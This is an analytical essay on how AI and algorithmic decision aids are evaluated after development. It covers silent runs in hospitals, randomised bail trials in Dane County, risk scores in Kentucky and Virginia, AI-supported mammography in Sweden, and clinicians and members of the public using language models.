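Published silent runs seem to be rare. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what happens to medical AI after its development, and only 18 studies met its criteria. Two of these ran a model on live patients while hiding its output, and a third mentioned the practice in early projects in Britain's National Health Service. The review doesn't cover everything, since the Michigan, Stanford and Duke runs are not among the 18. Hospitals may also do silent runs without publishing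 them, and nobody seems to know how often.

The Duke team reported only how often and when the model raised alarms, while the other silent runs described above measured accuracy. Kwong and colleagues also compared their model's results between boys and girls and across ultrasound machines, timed how long staff needed to get a prediction (less than a minute), and surveyed families. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that silent trials differ widely in terminology and reporting and that no formal guidance exists for them.

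The best-known guideline for early tests of medical AI is DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) present in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It places silent evaluation after computer-based testing and before small trials in which clinicians see the output, but its 27 checklist items apply only to those small trials. Vasey and colleagues reserve the word "live" for tests in which the decisions directly affect patients' care, so they would not call a silent run live, even though it uses current patients' cases. They list another guideline, STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy at the silent stage, but it would not cover an aid such as the one for missed appointments.

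### Holding back an alert that may be right

Kwong and colleagues describe a silent run as a minimal-risk setting, because patients get the same care they would get without the aid. But the hospital may have a correct warning that it does not pass on. At Duke, the developers could read alarms in a message channel as the alarms arrived, so a developer might have seen one about a child whose doctors had not yet thought of sepsis.

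Researchers run the tool silently because nobody yet knows whether its alarms are any good. Thirty alarms a day for two months is about 1,800, but if sepsis was as common as in the training data, only about 40 of the roughly 1,475 children had it. Passing on every alarm would have caused much needless worry and testing, and might have distracted staff from sicker children. It would also have affected the outcomes the researchers were trying to measure.

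This argument weakens as evidence builds up. If an aid has given useful early warnings for six months with few false alarms, it is harder to justify hiding the next warning. Researchers can deal with this by deciding in advance how long the run will last and what results would end it early. They can also store the scores unread until later, though that would have delayed the discovery at Duke.

The type of output also matters. A doctor can't directly verify a risk score of 0.9, but if an aid marks a possible tumour on a scan, a radiologist can look at the spot and decide within minutes whether to call the patient. A hospital could reasonably have a radiologist check such findings during a silent run while keeping risk scores hidden, as long as the researchers record each case where someone stepped in.

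## Trials and roll-outs in which people used the aid

A silent run can't show whether an aid would help decision-makers, so researchers have to let some of them use it and compare their decisions and the outcomes with those of people who decide without it. Some of the most informative studies come from American courts, where replays had raised high hopes. The New York replay suggested that an algorithm could reduce missed court appearances by up to a quarter without increasing jailing, if judges followed its ranking in every case.

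### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, newly arrested people appear before a court commissioner, whom most papers on the trial call the judge. The judge can order a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a written promise to return, or cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out of jail. In 2017 the county began testing a tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It adds up points for the defendant's age and criminal history, and gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new offence, and a warning flag for violent crime. Another set of rules uses these to recommend for or against cash bail.

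*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, in which court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order and prosecutors could not influence them, so the choice of which cases got a printout was effectively random. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family.

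Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 early cases, about 40% of the total.

| Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |

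The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it, a rise of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Reporting only the second figure would make the score look very influential, although the judge would have agreed in most of those cases anyway. The judge ordered cash bail about equally often in the two groups (25% and 26%), so the score affected who got cash bail more than how many people got it.

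### How the trial gets around hidden outcomes

More agreement is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. To judge that, we need to know what each defendant would have done on a signature bond, which we can't observe when the judge sets cash bail. Many defendants pay the bail and go home, and the court records how they behave, but they might have behaved differently with no money at stake. We therefore can't calculate the judge's error rate either with the score or without it, but random assignment lets us calculate the difference between the two rates.

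Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, with these invented results:

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 560 | 570 |
| Signature bond, new offence | 190 | 180 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

The judge made 10 fewer mistaken releases with the score. A judge can also make the mistake of ordering cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody knows how many times this happened, but because defendants were randomly assigned, both groups contain about the same number who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If that number is 700, the judge needlessly ordered cash bail for 140 of them without the score and 130 with it. If it is 650, the figures are 90 and 80. The difference is 10 either way, so the score reduced total mistakes by 20 per 1,000.

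In symbols, let $D=1$ mean a signature bond, let $Y=1$ mean a new offence, and let $Z=1$ mean that the judge saw the score. The change in the error rate is

$$\big[\Pr(D{=}1,Y{=}1\mid Z{=}1)-\Pr(D{=}1,Y{=}1\mid Z{=}0)\big]+\big[\Pr(D{=}1,Y{=}0\mid Z{=}0)-\Pr(D{=}1,Y{=}0\mid Z{=}1)\big].$$

Every term concerns defendants with a signature bond, whose behaviour is on record. In the example, this gives $(0.18-0.19)+(0.56-0.57)=-0.02$. Anyone who thinks needless cash bail is less serious than a mistaken release can give the second bracket a smaller weight.

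The method requires that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if the judge told some defendants about their scores and this changed how they behaved. It also requires that one case doesn't affect later ones. The same judge handled cases with and without the printout, and might have learned from the printouts which kinds of defendants the PSA scores as risky. That would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Imai and colleagues looked for effects of earlier cases and found no sign of them.

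In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge agreed with the score more often, but the judge's error rate did not change significantly, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new offence or a violent offence.

### The score without the judge

No group in the trial had its bail decided by the score alone, but much of what would have happened under that policy can be worked out from the data. In the group without the printout, the judge gave a signature bond to 195 defendants for whom the score recommended cash bail. The records show how these people behaved, and each one who stayed out of trouble is a known mistake by the score. The unknown outcomes are mainly those of the 89 defendants for whom the judge ordered cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond. As with selective labels in general, this leaves a range of possible results, but the range is fairly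 narrow because the judge was seldom stricter than the score.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. When they counted a needless bail order and a mistaken release equally, the score was clearly worse than the judge for violent offences, but the result for missed court dates was uncertain. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if a needless bail order counted at least 1.63 times as much as a mistaken release. For violent offences, 0.35 times was enough. The score was not clearly better at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

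Much of this result arises because the score was stricter than the judge, recommending cash bail for 36% of defendants when the judge ordered it for 25%. If about 6% of defendants would commit a violent offence on release, a score that recommends bail for 36% must do so needlessly for at least 30% of all defendants, even if it identifies every future offender. The same calculation gives a minimum of 19% for the judge. The same score with a higher cutoff might have done much better. The New York replay avoided this problem by having the algorithm jail exactly as many people as the judges had.

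The researchers also tried to work out when the judge should see the score. Their best rule was to show it only for defendants who had fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new offences and were also flagged for violence. This would have reduced the error rate for new offences by about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

### Results from the whole trial

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report on the trial. Decisions moved towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But outcomes hardly differed. Overall, 28% of defendants whose judge saw the score committed a new offence, compared with 27% of the others.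 There was also no significant difference in missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. One is that the PSA was not very good at separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail made little difference to what defendants did. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same way whatever the judge decided.

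The second explanation is a problem that a replay of the PSA's predictions could not have revealed. A replay tests how well the tool predicts who will miss court, but even perfect predictions would not prevent missed appearances if the judge's decision has no effect on whether people appear.

Griffin and colleagues conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, which is a little too strong. If 1,891 cases were about 40% of the trial, the whole trial had roughly 4,700, so its estimate for new offences is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Even among the defendants who scored 5, the score changed the type of bond for only about 13 in 100. If cash bail deters 5% of people, changing those 13 decisions would prevent less than one new offence per 100 defendants. The trial is good evidence that the PSA had no large effect, but it could not have detected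 an effect this small.

The Dane County trial also wasn't a direct test of the New York simulation. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated jailing the riskiest defendants, who then couldn't miss court, whereas defendants in Dane County could pay bail and leave. Their algorithm was more complex than the PSA.

### Kentucky

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. In a 2018 study reported by The Intercept (2020), the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. The rise was larger for defendants the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the overall rise had disappeared, and Stevenson says that judges were returning to their old habits.

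The initial rise in releases shows that a tool and a new law can together change what judges do. It is weaker evidence about the tool itself, because judges in the first months were also responding to the legislature's wish for more releases. Short trials can mislead, since researchers who had followed Kentucky's courts for only six months would have reported a large effect and missed its later decline.

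### Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2002 to keep the least risky quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The tool gave points for factors such as age, employment and criminal record. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, a ticked box on the front of the sentencing papers recommended an alternative punishment, but the judge was free to ignore the recommendation.

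In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) measured the tool's influence by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were almost identical except for the ticked box. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore paid some attention to the recommendation, but they followed it for fewer than half of the defendants who received it.

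Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after it was introduced. This method assumes that without the tool, sentences in the two groups would have changed in parallel. The assumption is fairly plausible because the state's detailed records of its sentencing rules show no other large change at the time. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores, but the overall incarceration rate stayed the same. The researchers found no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended, and judges seemed to use the tool less over time.

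The main reason seems to be that judges disagreed with the tool's recommendations for young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants get high scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation and compared the results with what judges did.

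| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older ones | If judges had always followed the tool | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of jail or prison | +15 percentage points | +4 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +53% | +12% |

In practice, the tool had only about a quarter of the simulated effect on young defendants. In the 2024 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Courts did not get this overall reduction, and the simulation assumed that judges would accept the longer sentences for the young, which many of them thought unfair.

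Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies, including the New York replay, may have overestimated how often judges make prediction mistakes, because judges may release risky young defendants on purpose. New York's release law is narrower than Virginia's sentencing law because it allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court, but New York judges may still be reluctant to jail teenagers.

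The researchers also tested two other explanations. One was that prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, which could have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up, but incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The other was that the tool might have predicted reoffending too weakly to help. No formula they tried explained more than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although the official score and their own version both separated many high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. It isn't clear how much the judges already knew about these differences in risk.

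Virginia's tool for sex offenders could only make the recommended range of sentences harsher, by raising the upper limit by 50%, 100% or 300% for people with high scores. But average sentences for rape fell after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame, because a judge who gave a short sentence could point to the official assessment if the person reoffended. They did not test this explanation. A replay of past cases probably would not have predicted the fall in sentences.

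### Judges who override the algorithm

Some evidence from real courts is more favourable to algorithms. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They estimated that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the better judges were less likely than the others to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked, while the others reacted to irrelevant details. The study covers only 62 judges, so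 the evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best.

Why did most judges lose to the algorithm in this study, when the judge in Dane County did better than the PSA? Part of the answer may be the choice of measure. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang look at the rate of misconduct among released defendants, which doesn't count needless bail. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend if released, and that a score is stricter than the judge:

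| | Judge | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released | 750 | 640 |
| Released and reoffended | 200 | 160 |
| Misconduct among those released | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Needless bail | 150 | 220 |
| All mistakes | 350 | 380 |

The score does better than the judge on misconduct among those released, but worse on total mistakes. If both had released the same number of people, the same one would have done better on both measures. A study that compares judge and algorithm at equal release rates tests only how well each ranks defendants. The Dane County comparison also included a cutoff that local policy had helped set.

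The studies also involved different tools and courts, which could explain most of the difference. The PSA may have been a weak tool in Dane County, or the judge there may have resembled the best 10% in the other study. Until someone applies both measures to the same court, we can't tell how much each factor matters.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The most favourable evidence in their review is a 2019 analysis that pooled 22 studies and found 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending where courts used such tools. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. A county that adopts a risk score often wants to jail fewer people anyway, and a simple before-and-after comparison attributes the whole change to the score. The better-designed studies in Virginia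 and Dane County found much smaller effects.

The review also finds little sign that judges rely too heavily on scores, which is a common fear among lawyers. In Virginia and Kentucky, judges' use of the tools declined over time. Laboratory studies also show little over-reliance. In one, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, participants with advice made better predictions than those without it, but did worse than the algorithm alone.

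### Mammography in Sweden

At least one large medical trial has broadly confirmed what replays had suggested. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to a procedure in which a commercial AI program first scored the mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on the images, according to The ASCO Post.

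In a Norwegian replay, *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation of 122 969 Mammography Examinations* (Larsen and colleagues, 2022), the same program, Transpara, had been tested on stored mammograms. It gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening and to 45% of the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening. These results suggested that radiologists could safely spend less time on low-scoring mammograms and might find many of the cancers they had been missing.

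In the trial, the radiologists' workload fell by 44%, according to the ASCO Post. This is close to the 45% drop in readings expected if only one mammogram in ten gets a second reader. The radiologists also found 29% more cancers, without more false alarms. The share of women without cancer who got a normal result was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates.

The second benefit, fewer interval cancers, is less certain. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which focus on these cancers. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. AusDoc's headline nevertheless calls it a 12% cut, and Lund University's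 *AI support in breast cancer screening* also presents it as a reduction. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was no worse than standard reading, and it did.

It is also unclear how much women benefited from the extra cancers that radiologists found at screening. Standard screening detected 73.8% of the cancers found by the end of follow-up. Since the other 93 were interval cancers, about 262 were detected at screening. The AI group had 29% more, or about 338. That is about 76 more cancers detected at screening, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the remaining 65 or so would presumably have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused any harm. Finding a dangerous cancer two years earlier may save a life, but women with harmless cancers are treated unnecessarily. The women in the AI group had fewer large and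 aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging, but the trial has not yet shown whether fewer women die.

The replay's 45% does not predict how much the number of interval cancers would fall. Roughly one woman in ten gets the top score of 10, and nearly all of them are healthy. A radiologist must decide which of these women to call back, and will rightly dismiss most of the warnings but also miss some that point to a real cancer. Even when a woman has cancer, her score of 10 may reflect a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast.

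### An eye-screening program in Thailand

Google's AI program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, had matched specialists on stored photographs, with more than 90% accuracy. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede and colleagues (2020) then observed how nurses used it at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the program refused to grade 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too low. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly, and slow internet connections delayed the results.

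When the program rejected a photograph, a nurse had to retake it or send the patient to a specialist, sometimes when the nurse could see nothing wrong with the eye. Rejecting the photographs was arguably right, because a guess from a blurred image could have been dangerous. The study was not a randomised trial and did not measure whether patients were better off, but it shows how a replay can miss this problem. If researchers remove poor photographs from the stored collection, the accuracy they report applies only to patients whose photographs turned out well.

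### Language models and clinicians

The Kenyan language-model aid described in the introduction belongs to Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the aid with clinicians who did not. The aid read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the aid. Patients' own reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups.

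At first, clinicians who could see the red warnings left the problem uncorrected in 35% to 40% of visits with such a warning, about as often as clinicians who could not see them. Penda then coached its staff and tracked how they responded, and that share fell to about 20%. Replaying the same notes through the aid would have given the same result before and after the coaching, because the quality of the warnings had not changed.

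The number of errors that reviewers counted is a better proxy for patients' health than agreement with a guideline, but it is still a proxy. Most patients at a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a study needs very many visits to detect an effect on recovery. Some of the aid's recommendations were harmful, so following its advice is not always good.

### A model alone and people using it

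The gap between an aid's answers and its users' decisions can be much larger when the users have no medical training. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

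| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Many of them left out important symptoms when they described the problem, so the model had less information than when it received the full description. In other conversations, the model mentioned the right condition, but the participant did not pick it out from the other suggestions. Published diagnostic puzzles have a related problem, because someone else has already chosen the relevant facts.

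When a second language model played the patient in place of the participants, it did better than they had, and its results were a poor guide to where people would fail. Researchers who want to test a chatbot for the public therefore can't substitute simulated conversations for real ones.

The three models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now well out of date. Newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms, which could close much of the gap. They have little room to improve at naming conditions from a full description, which the old models already did correctly 95% of the time. The experiment also used invented cases, and people who are in pain may describe it more carefully than volunteers reading about someone else's. The results are weak evidence about doctors, who know which symptoms matter and can recognise the right diagnosis in a list.

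### Slow trials and fast-changing aids

Dane County began randomising cases in 2017, and the final report came out in 2024. Such delays are hard to avoid, because the researchers had to wait two years to see whether defendants missed court or reoffended, and those running the Swedish trial had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear. The delay matters little for a points formula, because courts still use the same kind of formula. But if a hospital tested a language model for seven years, the model would be out of use by the time the trial ended.

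Most trials cover few places. The Dane County evidence comes from a small number of decision-makers in one county, and Griffin and colleagues are studying the PSA elsewhere to see whether the results hold. A trial also tests a whole procedure. In the Swedish trial, the program both sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious spots, and its users were experienced radiologists in a well-organised screening service. The results don't show which function helped, or how the program would do in a clinic with one inexperienced reader.

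Researchers can get more from a slow trial by reusing its data. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3 the PSA's inputs for each Dane County defendant and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. They then calculated the range of its possible error rates as they had for the PSA. Llama 3 would have ordered needless bail more often than the judge and made more mistakes overall. They told it to consider both unnecessary jail and the risks of release but not how to weigh them, so the result may reflect its strictness as much as its skill.

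Anyone could repeat this test with a current model in an afternoon, but that model may have been trained on the Dane County data, which have been public since 2023. The test would also be another replay of past cases, so no judge would have seen the model's advice.
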